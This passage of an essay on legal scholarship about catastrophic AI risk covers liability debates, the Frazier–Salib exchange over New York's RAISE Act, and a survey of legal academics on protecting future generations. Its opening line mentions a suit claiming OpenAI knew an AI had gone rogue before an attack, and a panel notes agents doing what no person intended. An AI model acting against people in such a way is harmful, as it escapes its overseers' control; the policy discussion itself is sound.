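A California court may now have to answer part of the question. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a public interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming it "straightforwardly violated California law". A win for the nonprofit would support the case for general law, but a loss might mean less because the court could rule that the nonprofit lacked standing to sue.

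Practitioners seem to take a middle position. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* on an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair business practices were a starting point. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said. The panellists still saw gaps, for example when several parties have modified a publicly available model, or when no person intended what an agent did.

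### Frazier and Salib on targeted laws

Kevin Frazier helped write the 2024 research agenda, and Lawfare has introduced him on its podcast as a co-director of CLAIR, the professors' network. Yet he opposed New York's RAISE Act, one of the first bills aimed specifically at catastrophic AI risk. Peter Salib, who also helped write the agenda, replied in June 2025 with *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*.

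The bill then before the governor applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety plan and use appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. By Salib's account, Frazier had four objections. The penalties of $10 million to $30 million might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. New York's attorney general might lack the resources to enforce the law well. Words such as "appropriate" were vague. There might also be too few independent auditors.

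Salib accepted that these are real problems, but said the same objections could be made to almost any law. He thought the bill handled them better than most because it exempted nearly all start-ups, barred private lawsuits and let companies choose their own safeguards. He also doubted that Congress would offer anything better. Frazier supported a ban on state AI laws in the hope of a uniform federal law. Salib argued that because the Trump administration opposed safety regulation, the ban would leave the country with no AI safety laws.

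Frazier makes a stronger case in his article with Dickinson, published three months later. They argue that the computing thresholds in such bills will eventually cover many ordinary models, and that requiring audits achieves nothing if the government can't evaluate them. They cite environmental impact statements as a comparison. These can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, and little information exists on whether the benefits justify the cost.

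Dickinson and Frazier also suggest how to write a better statute. It could expire unless legislators renew it, take effect only once an agency can enforce it, and require a later review of whether it worked. Waiting until an agency can enforce the statute would deal neatly with the shortage of auditors. But they then say that politicians probably won't write statutes like this. That leaves Dickinson and Frazier open to criticism from Salib, who wants people to compare a bill with what they are likely to get if it fails.

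Later events mostly support Salib's reading of the politics. The Senate dropped the ban on state laws, and California and New York had each enacted a frontier AI law by the end of 2025. It will take longer to find out whether he is right about the policy, because New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The exchange shows newcomers how much disagreement scholars in the field tolerate. Salib says he is sceptical of AI regulation in general, and he counts Rozenshtein, who co-wrote the agenda with him, among his opponents on state laws. A candidate who thinks AI could kill millions of people can still oppose the leading bills, and saying so in a job talk may reassure a faculty that she is a scholar rather than a campaigner.

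### How much acceptance the work has won

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, two founders of the Legal Priorities Project, ran the largest survey that bears on the question. They questioned more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and described the results in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The academics rated, from 0 to 100, how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. They wanted roughly two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law provides.

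Of the respondents, 74.5 percent also agreed that law can predictably and feasibly influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 40.9 percent agreed that it can do so at least 1,000 years from now. The answers were similar when Martínez and Winter asked specifically about risks from AI. They conclude that protecting the far future is common sense among legal academics, and that advocates should spend less time on persuasion and more on turning the principle into law.

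This is encouraging for the field, but it doesn't measure support for work on frontier AI. Respondents could easily agree that the law should protect future people, because the questions didn't cover what they would give up for it. A professor could have answered with climate change in mind, and the Environmental Law Institute notes that climate and environmental law featured in several of the questions. Martínez and Winter also finished the survey before the release of ChatGPT, so the results don't reflect legal academics' views of the articles written since. Researchers could now survey legal academics on whether they would hire someone who writes about catastrophic AI risk, which is what Ana needs to know.

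Matthew Sag's roundtable at Emory Law is open to papers on any legal issue in AI, and authors compete for places, so an invitation to present work on catastrophic risk suggests that scholars outside the field consider it worth discussing. Salib and Frazier have both taken part. But Frazier also writes about other questions in AI law, and participants are asked not to share drafts publicly, so it's hard to tell how many papers on catastrophe the organisers have accepted.

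Citations by critics would be better evidence, because critics have no reason to favour the field, but there are few so far. In the introduction to *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson cites Calo and many other technology law scholars, but none of the nine main articles on catastrophic AI risk listed earlier. He wrote with Frazier, so he presumably knew of the field. Ramakrishnan engages with Weil's proposal at length, but he belongs to the same small group. A long published attack on one of these articles by a privacy or platform scholar would be a good sign, because people rarely spend months refuting work they consider unimportant.

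Technology law scholars have collaborated on this work more than they have cited it. Jonathan Zittrain, who has written about internet law since the 1990s, co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. The paper's subject makes it easy to join, because someone who cares mainly about fraud or copyright can want AI systems to respect the law without believing that they might kill everyone. Such a person would find less to agree with in Weil's proposal, which may be why Weil is still its main defender.
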